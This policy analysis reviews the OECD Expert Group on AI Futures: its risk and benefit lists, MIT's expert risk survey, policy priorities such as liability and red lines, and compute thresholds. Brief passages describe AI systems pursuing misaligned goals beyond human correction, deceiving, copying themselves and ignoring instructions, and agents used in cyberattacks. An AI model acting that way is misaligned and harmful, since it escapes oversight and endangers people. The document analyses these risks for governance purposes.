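The Strategic Foresight Unit next planned to collect probability estimates. Kierzenkowski told the June 2024 meeting that the unit was working with Hypermind, a forecasting company, on a collective forecast of the benefits and risks that the Expert Group had identified. Invitations were to go out in July. According to the OECD, the plan was to compare the experts' answers with those of "superforecasters", people who have a good record of predicting events but need not know much about AI. The method was new to the organisation, and the unit treated it as an experiment.

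Asking for probabilities would have addressed two of the survey's weak points. A probability separates the likelihood of a risk from its severity. If the question has a date, the answer can also be compared with what happened, which an importance score does not allow. One common measure is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An expert who gave 70% to something that never happened has an error of 0.49, while a forecaster who gave it 20% has an error of 0.04. Over many questions, such errors show whether specialist knowledge made people more accurate or only more confident.

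The comparison is also relevant to the complaint about familiarity. If AI experts rated a risk as far more likely than the superforecasters did, the gap alone would not show whether the experts understand the risk better or whether people who worry about AI tend to become AI experts. If one group did better on questions that resolve within a year or two, that would be some reason to trust its judgement, but weaker evidence that it is right about a catastrophe in 2040.

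The OECD does not appear to have published any results from the exercise, which is also absent from the summaries of the next two meetings. There are therefore still no public probabilities to go with the survey's scores.

### The 2025 deep dives

When the group planned its second year, several members said that 65 people were too many for everyone to contribute properly in one meeting and asked for smaller sub-groups. Members also disagreed about how much attention artificial general intelligence deserved. In November 2024 the group agreed that scenarios were its main strength, and in March 2025 the co-chairs proposed two "deep dives", each led by a sub-group. The OECD summary of the March meeting has the details.

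Rossi introduced the sub-group on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue objectives by taking actions with some independence. She distinguished actions that change the world, such as transferring money, from the use of tools and information sources, and both of these from the system's choice of which tools or sources to use. The sub-group's task was limited to collecting definitions and finding real examples, but one expert still doubted that "agentic AI" was a coherent category, because engineers build these systems in such different ways. Others asked whether the user or the developer should be liable when an agent ignores its instructions. An employee of Anthropic also demonstrated the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the meeting, so some of the evidence members saw came from a company with a commercial interest in the technology.

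Schönstein presented the other deep dive, on what AI might be able to do by 2035. Its four scenarios were a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative advance. Each would cover how well systems perform particular tasks, how many kinds of task they can handle, and whether they keep learning after training. The group would gather evidence for and against each scenario and then assess their relative likelihood. Scenario exercises do not ordinarily assess likelihood. Doing so brings this one closer to forecasting and makes it easier to criticise, which is probably an advantage.

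Several experts objected that the four scenarios varied along only one dimension. AI futures could also differ in how reliable the systems are, whether their values match people's, who controls the leading models and how governments regulate them. Two very capable systems, one that follows instructions and one that does not, would call for quite different policies, yet both would count as "transformative". Other experts replied that scenarios with too many variables cannot be rigorous or comparable. The proposed compromise was to settle the technical scenarios first and add the social and political context later.

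Members also wanted nearer dates, because an advance by 2030 would leave governments little time. They agreed that it would be useful to look at 2027, 2030 and 2035. Some doubted that continual learning belonged in the framework, since a developer can achieve much the same effect by updating a model regularly. They suggested agency, autonomy or long-term planning instead. Russell said another survey of members would follow to help refine the framework. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) also has four scenarios, set in 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

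## Which future risks and benefits the experts put first

The OECD published the main paper to come out of the 2023 survey on 14 November 2024. These are its ten priority risks, in the order of the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a blog post about the paper:

1. more sophisticated cyberattacks
2. manipulation, disinformation and fraud
3. races between companies or countries in which safety loses out
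4. AI systems whose objectives do not match what people want
5. concentration of power in a few companies or countries
6. accidents and disasters in critical systems, such as hospitals and power grids
7. invasive surveillance and loss of privacy
8. governments that cannot keep up with the technology
9. systems that nobody can explain or hold anyone accountable for
10. greater inequality and poverty

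### Selected, but perhaps not ranked

The OECD does not describe the numbered lists as rankings. Rossi told members in June 2024 that the draft report prioritised the "top 10 most important items" of each kind, according to the OECD (2024) summary of that meeting, but this describes how the items were chosen, not how they were ordered. The OECD abstract names five of the risks, and DataGuidance's legal-news item *OECD publishes report on future AI risks, benefits, and policy* names eight. Both follow the same order as the post, so the order probably comes from the paper. Since any list has to start with something, the fact that cyberattacks come first does not show that the experts worried about them most.

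Neither the OECD's abstract nor its post gives scores or a measure of disagreement, so a reader who has only the ten names cannot tell how close the eleventh risk came to the tenth, or whether the group was united or divided on a given risk. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) provides some evidence of agreement. It reports that early results from September 2023 showed "particular convergence" on controlling dangerous models and limiting concentrations of power. Members also seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would do harm, but that more controlled release might be useful.

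### How the ten risks cause harm

According to the OECD post, all ten of the future risks it lists are already present. This is true if one example of each risk is enough. But most of the ten range from harms that happen every week to disasters that have never happened, and a mild case is only limited evidence about the disasters.

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and lowers the skill an attacker needs. A model can write a convincing phishing message to trick someone into giving up a password, or look for weaknesses in the software that runs an energy grid. According to PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*, a trade-press account, the paper links generative AI to an 8% rise in cyberattacks in 2023, especially phishing and ransomware. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI. In November 2025 the AI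 company Anthropic reported a clearer case, in which hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. By the company's own account, AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and only a few of the attacks succeeded.

With AI, one person can manipulate others by producing thousands of realistic but false articles, voices or videos. The OECD expects that people may eventually fabricate whole histories or online communities. PPC Land mentions "compositional deepfakes", which build a believable but invented story. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter on many of the same topics, cites 2023 research that found no reliable way to detect AI-generated content. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary.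 The calls showed how easy voice imitation had become, but not that it changes elections. According to PPC Land, the paper acknowledges that some experts think fears of AI disinformation are overblown.

Surveillance can do harm whether or not it works well. A government that can follow everyone by facial recognition, or censor conversations as they happen, can easily suppress opposition. A faulty system leads to false accusations. The OECD chapter cites a 2018 case in China in which a system for catching jaywalkers mistook a face on the side of a bus for a jaywalker. It also mentions wrongful arrests, mostly in communities of colour. Better accuracy would prevent these errors but make it even easier to suppress opposition.

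Misaligned objectives arise because developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on something easier to measure. The OECD's example is a system that screens job applications and learns from past hiring to repeat past discrimination. Researchers described a real case in *Science* in October 2019. American hospitals were choosing patients for extra care with an algorithm that predicted medical costs instead of illness. Because less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

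In the same entry, the OECD post mentions "possible catastrophic consequences" as AI becomes more autonomous. Both the biased score and the catastrophe start from a gap between the measured objective and the intended one. In the hospital case, people could find and correct the fault. The catastrophic case also assumes that systems are much more capable and that people can no longer correct them.

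The entry on critical systems ranges from wrong diagnoses and traffic accidents to the collapse of a financial market or the loss of a city's water supply. DataGuidance describes this very wide category as "minor and serious" incidents. The evidence in the OECD chapter is a count of press reports, in which incidents and hazards involving generative AI rose steeply from 2022. The count is not limited to critical systems, and some of the rise must reflect journalists' growing interest and the growing number of users.

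Opacity, meaning that nobody can explain a system, does harm mostly by making other risks harder to deal with. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a model cannot easily contest the decision if the bank does not know the reason for it. The OECD chapter distinguishes two causes. The first is technical, since developers often cannot trace how a large model reached its answer. The second is commercial, since companies may withhold what they know about training data, and customers who use a model only through an online interface cannot inspect it. More research could reduce technical opacity, but a government could end much of the commercial kind by requiring disclosure.

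In a competitive race, two companies might both prefer six months of safety testing, but each fears that the other will release first and take the customers, so both test for one month. DataGuidance describes the result of this risk, AI that companies build and release with too little attention to safety, while the OECD post describes its cause. The difference affects policy because an agreement between rivals could solve the problem if rivalry causes it, but not if companies would neglect safety even without rivals. Evidence is also harder to get than for fraud or cyberattacks, because outsiders rarely see which tests a company would have run with more time.

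Power concentrates because training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power and money. According to the OECD chapter, only rich companies and a few well-funded organisations and governments have been able to develop such models, and the supply chain for chips is also highly concentrated. In June 2024, members of the Expert Group added that whoever controls compute has an outsized influence on what researchers try next. In the extreme case, some experts argue, companies or states could turn control of key AI systems into political power. The chapter notes that models anyone can download reduce this concentration, but bad actors can download them too.

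The experts list slow government as a risk because rules and regulators lag behind the technology, leaving nobody clearly responsible when something goes wrong. The OECD chapter gives the example of generative AI, where late regulation may damage public information in ways that are difficult or impossible to repair. Inequality is also a risk, and it grows if rich people and rich countries get useful AI first. Members of the Expert Group pointed out in June 2024 that some regions have vast computing resources while others have almost none. Like races and concentration of power, these two risks worsen by degree and don't happen on a single date.

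### The ten benefits

The OECD lists the priority benefits as follows:

1. faster scientific breakthroughs
2. economic growth and higher productivity
3. less poverty and inequality
4. progress on global challenges such as climate change
5. better decisions and forecasts
6. better production and distribution of information
7. better healthcare and education
8. better jobs
9. more capable citizens and civil society groups
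10. more transparent and accountable institutions

A place on the list of benefits means less than a place on the list of risks, because the OECD kept ten of 21 benefits but only ten of 38 risks.

The evidence of benefits is strongest in science. AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, has changed a field of biology, and the OECD chapter also cites progress in nuclear fusion and new antibodies against disease. The case for education and healthcare depends more on what AI could do. It could give every pupil the kind of personal tutoring that only some families can afford, or reduce doctors' workload. However, PPC Land reports that the paper also warns that earlier educational technologies sometimes fell short of what was promised.

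The OECD cites estimates that AI will raise global GDP by between 1% and 7% by 2033. The top of that range amounts to about 0.7% a year over ten years. The OECD also mentions a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if developers build artificial general intelligence. Spread over thirty years, that would take growth of about 8% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever sustained for that long. The estimates differ this much because the people who made them disagree about what kind of technology AI will become. Evidence from companies that already use AI is inconclusive. According to PPC Land, the paper notes that these firms tend to be more productive, but that it is hard to show that AI is the reason, and well-run firms may simply adopt new technology sooner.

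Several of the benefits are the opposites of listed risks. AI may reduce inequality or increase it, inform people or deceive them, and make institutions easier or harder to hold to account. On inequality, the OECD says AI could cut poverty substantially if the gains are widely shared. Whether AI improves jobs also depends on how companies use it, since they can automate dull and dangerous tasks or monitor their employees all day. The experts' choices here are better read as outcomes that policy could push in either direction than as predictions.

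### Why a likely harm can outrank a disaster

Importance was a single score covering both size and probability, so a moderate harm that is almost certain could rank above a severe one that is unlikely.

Here is an invented example. An expert compares two risks over the next ten years:

| | AI-assisted fraud | Epidemic started with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 1% |
| Cost if it happens | $20 billion | $1,000 billion |
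| Probability times cost | $18 billion | $10 billion |
| Actionability score | 7 | 3 |

Fraud ranks above the epidemic, even though the epidemic would cost fifty times as much. This ranking is fragile, because an expert who puts the epidemic's probability at 2% instead of 1% gets an expected loss of $20 billion, which reverses the order, and nobody can reliably tell 1% from 2% for an event that has never happened. Multiplying probability by loss also assumes that a loss fifty times as large is exactly fifty times as bad. It could easily be worse, since economies absorb fraud every year, while a severe enough epidemic would kill many of the people needed for the recovery.

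No member had to do this arithmetic, and some may have given extra weight to disasters. The scores do not show who did.

The actionability rule that Hobbs used to choose material for the 2023 scenarios would probably exclude the epidemic, even if it ranked first for importance. Like-minded countries can do a lot about fraud but little about an epidemic that one laboratory outside the group could start.

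The OECD may have used the same rule to choose the ten priorities, but the post does not describe one, and Rossi mentioned only importance. The outcome is consistent with a filter, since each of the six undesirable features that Hobbs drew from the survey has a counterpart among the ten risks, and only surveillance and accidents in critical systems are new. This is weak evidence, though, because ranking on importance alone might have produced much the same overlap.

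In June 2024 one member suggested that the group favour the risks with the most empirical support and the largest impact, instead of jumping to artificial general intelligence. This would have made the list easier to defend, but it would also have tilted it further towards harms that have already happened, and the group's purpose was to look beyond those.

### MIT's survey of 272 experts

Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel and many colleagues asked a more precise question in a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer a questionnaire, see how the group answered, and then answer again. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause harm at each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

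The experts considered two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-wide collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

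| | OECD survey (2023) | MIT study (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How important is the item for governments, and how much can like-minded countries do? | How likely is each level of harm? |
| Probability and severity | One combined score | Separate |
| Panel | A standing group of 54 to 65 or so members | 272 experts |
| Rounds of scoring | One | Three |
| Period | 10 to 20 years for actionability | 2025 to 2030 |
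| Risks | 43 at the time of scoring | 24 |

Under business as usual, the experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The five with the most severe expected harm were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

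If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied chance is lower. An attack with an AI-designed weapon, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe counted under all 18 headings, the total could be as low as 10%. The study's figures are compatible with either extreme.

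The word "catastrophe" also covers events of very different severity. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and at that rate a million deaths would be at least a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. Part of the 10% may therefore refer to expensive events that fall far short of mass death or the collapse of essential systems.

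The published figures are means. If a fifth of the experts said 50% and the rest said 1%, the mean would be 10.8%, even though four in five thought a catastrophe very unlikely. A minority's high estimates could raise the mean in the same way in a larger panel.

It also does not make the panel representative. Many of the study's authors were also respondents, and people who agree to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk probably take the subject more seriously than those who decline. The study did reach people missing from the OECD's group, including researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but MIT says the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

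MIT's design has a large advantage over the OECD's because experts judged each risk with and without mitigations, which separates a risk's severity from how much anyone can do about it. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with pragmatic efforts their chance of catastrophe fell to 10% or less. The chance for concentration of power stayed above 10%, so an official can see that this risk is both serious and hard to reduce. In the OECD's scheme, a risk that is hard to reduce has low actionability, which would have counted against it if the OECD did use a filter.

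The two lists overlap considerably. Cyberattacks, AI races and concentration of power are among both the OECD's ten risks and MIT's five most severe. The lists differ on disinformation. The OECD's entry is mainly about people who deceive on purpose, which MIT counts under other headings, while MIT's "false information" means falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently.

The biggest gap in the OECD's list of ten risks is biological and chemical weapons, which MIT groups with cyberattacks and puts near the top. Defence is outside the OECD's remit, and few like-minded countries could stop a determined attacker elsewhere, so both the OECD's mandate and its survey question made these weapons less likely to be included. Environmental harm is also missing, perhaps because the OECD had a separate expert group on AI compute and climate, though its list of benefits mentions the climate. Job losses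 are not among the ten risks either, but the OECD covers them in its policy priorities.

MIT's five most severe risks omit several of the OECD's ten, such as surveillance and opacity. Some omissions are unavoidable because MIT's list is half as long. The most surprising one is misalignment, which MIT calls "AI pursuing its own goals". The two lists cover different periods, and a danger that depends on more capable systems will look smaller over five years than over twenty. Their categories also differ. MIT's "dangerous capabilities" includes deception and a system's ability to spread copies of itself, so an expert who feared an uncontrollable AI could have recorded much of that fear there.

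## The ten policy priorities and how far governments have acted on them

The OECD's 2024 paper also kept ten of the Expert Group's 66 policy options, about one in seven. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, a later OECD paper on anticipatory governance and AI, reprint all ten. Most of them respond to one or two of the ten priority risks:

| Priority | What a government would do | Main risk it responds to |
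|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules, including on liability | Settle who pays when an AI system causes harm | Slow government, lack of accountability |
| Red lines | Restrict or prevent certain uses of AI | Surveillance, manipulation |
| Disclosure | Get developers to publish key facts about some systems | Systems nobody can explain |
| Risk management | Make sure organisations check high-risk systems throughout their life | Accidents in critical systems |
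| Easing races | Agree on safety standards with other governments | Races in which safety loses out |
| Safety research | Fund work on alignment, testing and explanation | Misaligned objectives |
| Education and retraining | Help workers adapt to AI | Inequality |
| Public empowerment | Give citizens and civil society a say | Harm to democracy |
| Limiting concentrated power | Protect competition and fund public alternatives | Concentration of power |
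| Support for specific benefits | Pay for useful applications, such as in healthcare | None |

None of the ten priorities is aimed specifically at cyberattacks, the first risk listed. Better testing and risk management would help, but a criminal who has downloaded a model can ignore both.

The priorities are worded more strongly in some documents than in others. Perset and colleagues' version, which the Digital Policy Committee approved in December 2024, recommends that governments "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" red-line uses and "require or promote" disclosure. The OECD blog post about the 2024 paper uses stronger wording, with explicit bans and a requirement that developers disclose how they built and tested their models. A voluntary code could satisfy the first version but not the second.

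### The gap analysis

The 2024 paper also compares the priorities with what governments were already doing. According to the OECD summary of a June 2024 meeting, Rossi told members that this analysis would identify where action had begun and where gaps might remain. The blog post mentions two gaps: governments need to invest more in AI foresight, and they have given too little thought to a future in which very advanced AI displaces so much labour that wages and employment change fundamentally.

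At the June meeting, members also pointed out a gap in that laws and voluntary commitments mostly cover the companies that develop AI and largely leave out the compute providers that rent chips to them. One expert compared these providers to banks, which can suspend a credit card when a payment looks fraudulent. A cloud company could similarly pause a suspicious training run until the customer explained it. However, banks see millions of frauds and know what they look like, while nobody has much experience of recognising a dangerous training run from the outside.

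Perset and colleagues considered many governments' efforts still nascent. The OECD had identified 65 national AI policy initiatives by January 2026, according to *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper by Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation. This count can overstate progress because it includes published strategies, whether or not governments carry them out.

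### Liability

If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the hospital, the software vendor and the developer of the underlying model can each blame the others, and the patient may not know whom to sue. Clear liability rules settle in advance who is responsible. The OECD's post stresses the certainty these rules give to developers, businesses and consumers. The larger benefit for safety is that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

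The European Union has made some progress with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

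The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not, for example, an unfair refusal of a loan. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Liability also works poorly for catastrophes. If a company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most about 5% of their losses. The company would have a financial reason to avoid bankruptcy, but no further reason to limit damage beyond the point that would bankrupt it. Governments reduce this problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance. The EU directive does not require insurance for AI.

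### Red lines as restricted uses

In the 2024 paper, a red line is a use of AI that governments should restrict or prevent, whereas the threshold survey applied the term to capabilities. The same facial recognition software, for example, can unlock a phone or identify everyone at a protest. A government can ban the second use and still allow the first without measuring how capable the software is.

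Bans on harmful uses work by deterring people who would choose those uses. This is a serious limit for advanced AI, because deterrence cannot work in a loss-of-control case, where nobody chooses the harmful use.

The OECD's post gives two tests for a red-line use: it could severely infringe human rights, or it is prone to misuse. The second test is too broad to be a rule because it would cover ordinary chatbots, which criminals can use to write phishing messages but few people want to ban.

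Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of AI uses, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The list also includes police use of live facial recognition in public, except for certain serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person.

### The proposal on high-risk industries

In November 2024 Yuko Harayama, the head of GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo, presented the Expert Group with a proposal for a 2025 project called "AI Red Lines in High-Risk Industries". She also presented proposals on agentic AI and safety by design. According to the OECD summary, the red lines project would have reviewed existing red lines in high-risk sectors, then identified red lines that were technically achievable and politically feasible.

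Both conditions are sensible, since a ban is of little use if nobody can detect a breach or no government will adopt it. But together they favour bans on things that few powerful people want to do, so a list that met both could easily leave out the most dangerous uses.

One expert thought the proposal was timely because the EU's first bans were about to apply and officials would have to work out what they covered. The expert also warned that bans can block useful applications, and suggested studying how to prohibit harmful practices with fewer side effects. The AI Act's drafters had already faced this problem with the ban on reading emotions at work, which could have covered systems that detect when a pilot or driver is falling asleep. The Act therefore does not count fatigue as an emotion.

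The group chose to focus on scenarios instead. The OECD does not appear to have published a study based on the red-lines proposal, although GPAI members were reviewing the proposal separately and may have used parts of it.

Civil society groups took the idea further in a September 2025 post on the OECD blog, the last in a series on red lines. They defined red lines as non-negotiable prohibitions on both uses and behaviours of AI systems. For behaviours, they wanted developers to prove in advance that a system would not cross the line. This addresses the loss-of-control gap, because it puts a duty on the developer even when no user intends harm. It is also much harder to satisfy, because good behaviour in a thousand tests does not prove that a system will behave well in every situation.

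The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a session in Athens where participants identified risks they believed nobody should ever permit. They then assessed what enforcement would require, including political support, clear definitions and ways of measuring a breach. The OECD proposal would have covered similar questions.

### Disclosure and risk management

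Disclosure requirements mainly target information that companies have but do not share. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is one of the first disclosure laws for advanced AI. The largest developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, report on new models when they release them, and normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. This exemption is reasonable, but it lets companies make the first decision about what to withhold from the public.

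For risk management, the OECD has written guidance of its own. OECD (2026), in its due diligence guidance for responsible AI, sets out six steps, which a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications might follow like this:

1. The bank makes responsible conduct part of its policies and management systems.
2. It looks for harm, for instance by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants from different neighbourhoods.
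3. It corrects the model, or stops using it.
4. It checks whether the correction worked.
5. It tells people what it found and did.
6. It compensates applicants whom it wrongly refused, or helps others to do so.

The guidance also maps each step to provisions in existing frameworks, which should help companies that have to satisfy several at once. But it is not binding, and a bank that skips the second step won't find the problems it needs to correct. This step is hard with advanced AI even for a careful company, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Participants quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, thought current tests were often inadequate.

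### Races and safety research

Two rival companies could end a race by agreeing to spend six months on safety testing, but that agreement might be illegal. EU competition law prohibits companies from agreeing to limit technical development unless they can show, among other things, that consumers benefit and that the restriction is necessary. A safety pact might meet these conditions, but the companies would be taking a legal risk. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, because two market leaders that jointly delay new products in the name of safety may also be protecting their profits.

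A government can remove the problem by requiring the six months of testing by law, so the two companies need no pact. The law doesn't bind a rival abroad, which can use those months to catch up.

The priority is ambiguous on this point. Perset and colleagues write that race dynamics could "limit fair competition and result in harms", which suggests that a race distorts competition. In many cases the race is ordinary competition, and the harm arises because customers cannot see how safe a product is. Independent testing could then do more good than a slowdown, because companies would benefit from being safe.

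The OECD's post recommends global safety standards. Nine countries and the EU took a step towards them in November 2024 by launching the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which works on common testing methods but has no power over when a company releases a model. Slowing down AI development is more contentious. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a panel that included Russell and the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, was collaborative until it discussed the race between companies and how hard slowdowns would be to implement.

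Governments can fund safety research without anyone else's consent. The OECD's post lists explainability, alignment with human values, accountability and tests for dangerous capabilities as research subjects. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million (roughly $20 million). By comparison, OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

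Public money may matter more than the amounts suggest. In June 2024 one member of the Expert Group argued that AI research had become less creative since companies took over from universities, because it now focuses on products. Members asked how to "reboot" academic research. Academics are free to study failures that companies have no commercial reason to publicise, but they often lack the compute to work on the largest models.

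Safety research can also speed up the AI race. Researchers interested in alignment developed a technique for training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots better at following instructions and much easier to sell. A government that wants safety without faster progress would do better to fund tests for dangerous behaviour than methods that make models more useful, though the distinction is not always clear.

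### Concentrated power and the other priorities

To limit concentrated power, the OECD recommends fair competition, stronger regulators, international cooperation, and digital public goods that anyone can use. A 2026 OECD policy brief on AI markets finds that the market for foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, has been dynamic over the past three years, but that structural risks persist elsewhere in the supply chain. A government that looks only at competition between chatbots could therefore miss that the companies offering them all depend on the same few suppliers.

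Competition authorities can act on AI under existing law. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini assistant. The ruling came in a case about Google's search engine that the US government had filed in 2020, before Gemini existed. A remedy that takes five years may come too late in a market that changes every few months.

Several of the other priorities can make concentration worse. If a risk-management law cost every developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 40% for one earning $5 million. Exempting small companies helps if they build less dangerous systems, which is roughly true today because the most capable models are expensive to train.

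Public goods conflict with red lines more directly. Once a government has helped put a capable model online for everyone, it cannot take the model away from people who use it for a banned purpose. In November 2024, members of the Expert Group noted that the risks and benefits of openness depend on context, and called for systematic ways to evaluate the trade-off. Without such methods, a ministry that promotes open models and a ministry that enforces bans can both follow the OECD's advice and still undo each other's work.

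### Which priorities need the major powers

The Expert Group scored actionability by what like-minded countries could do together, and by that standard most of the ten priorities are promising. A single country can retrain workers, fund research, consult its citizens and ban uses of AI on its own territory. Governments can also use AI to consult citizens. Perset and colleagues cite Chatico, a virtual agent in Colombia that serves as an official channel for citizens. They caution that governments should involve citizens only when there is room to influence the decision.

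Liability, disclosure and risk management rules work best in a large market, because companies will accept conditions to sell there. They lose their force when a developer uses a model only internally or leaves the market. The United States can do far more about concentrated power than any other OECD member, because most of the leading companies are based there, but it may not want to weaken them.

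Easing AI races requires both the United States and China, but China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. The experts still included this priority in the final ten, so they must have thought it important enough to list anyway, or believed that allies could at least slow the race among themselves. Some on the Chinese side are interested in setting limits. The ITU reports that Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University called for continued investment in research to define red lines, and that Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI proposed an international effort to define them.

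The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper that draws on 714 documents from the UN, the OECD and two other international bodies, recommends that countries cooperate in specific domains instead of first agreeing on broad principles. Rival countries could, for instance, share a definition of an AI accident while disagreeing about surveillance. This is a good way to start, but small agreements do not necessarily lead to a large one. A country may share accident data and still refuse to slow down AI development, because slowing down requires a sacrifice that sharing data does not.

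### Replies from business, workers and civil society

Business at OECD supports much of the list. Its February 2026 paper calls for clear accountability along the chain from developer to user, risk-based rules that build on existing law, shared tools for testing and redress, and public incentives for retraining. Business at OECD also wants governments to adopt AI quickly, including AI agents that handle routine enquiries and benefit applications.

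The sharpest disagreement is over disclosure. The business paper lists compulsory disclosure of model weights or source code among the trade barriers that governments should reduce. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Under the OECD priority, developers would disclose how they built and tested a model, which they can do without releasing its weights or source code. Keeping weights private also has a safety benefit, so a government could accept the business objection and still demand detailed test results.

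Business at OECD lists nine areas for OECD action, from innovation and trade to healthcare and agriculture. None is devoted to the safety of advanced AI, AI races or concentrated power. Its main argument for safety is that people adopt what they trust. It cites a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which 46% were willing to trust AI, although 66% used it regularly. The argument is fair for everyday products, where customers notice failures, but weak for a rare catastrophe, because customers may trust a system completely until it fails, and a company gains little from preventing a risk its customers cannot see.

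Trade unions have their own advisory committee at the OECD, and the retraining priority affects their members most directly. The business paper treats workers mainly as people who need skills to adopt AI. The OECD's post raises two problems that training does not solve. Employers can use AI to monitor staff in ways that undermine labour rights, and very advanced systems might replace workers faster than new jobs appear. The ten priorities do not include collective bargaining, which unions would normally use to address such monitoring.

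## The four kinds of threshold and how each works

Most of the ten priorities don't specify when a government or company has to act on a particular AI system. A threshold sets that point in advance. Thresholds became a mainstream policy topic in May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and when it would consider them "intolerable". According to the UK government, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Nobody can enforce this promise, and each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company with very lax ones could keep it without changing anything.

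In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI that could help people build biological and chemical weapons, but they left setting those thresholds for later.

The OECD opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* that summer. The consultation links thresholds to the Expert Group, which had ranked controlled development and deployment of high-risk systems among the most important actions. It also reports a criticism that existing thresholds, often set as an amount of computing power, are somewhat arbitrary.

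By then, people were using "threshold" to mean several different things. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the OECD's paper on the results, defines four kinds. Its definitions draw heavily on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which Schuett also co-wrote.

| Threshold | Quantity measured | Earliest useful measurement | Typical response to crossing it |
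|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Before training, as an estimate | Notify a regulator, test the model, assess its risks |
| Capability | What the model can do, set against its mitigations | During training | Add safeguards, or pause |
| Red line | Whether the model has a capability that no safeguard makes acceptable | During training | Stop development or shut the system down |
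| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Whenever someone can estimate it | Reduce the risk or do not go ahead |

### Training compute thresholds

Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can estimate training compute:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

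10,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This run falls just short. Three more days of training would put it over the threshold, as would running the chips at 45% utilisation instead of 40%. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the training dates therefore cannot tell whether the run exceeded the threshold.

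The developer can also estimate the number of operations before training starts. For the most common type of language model, a rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁵ operations on any hardware.

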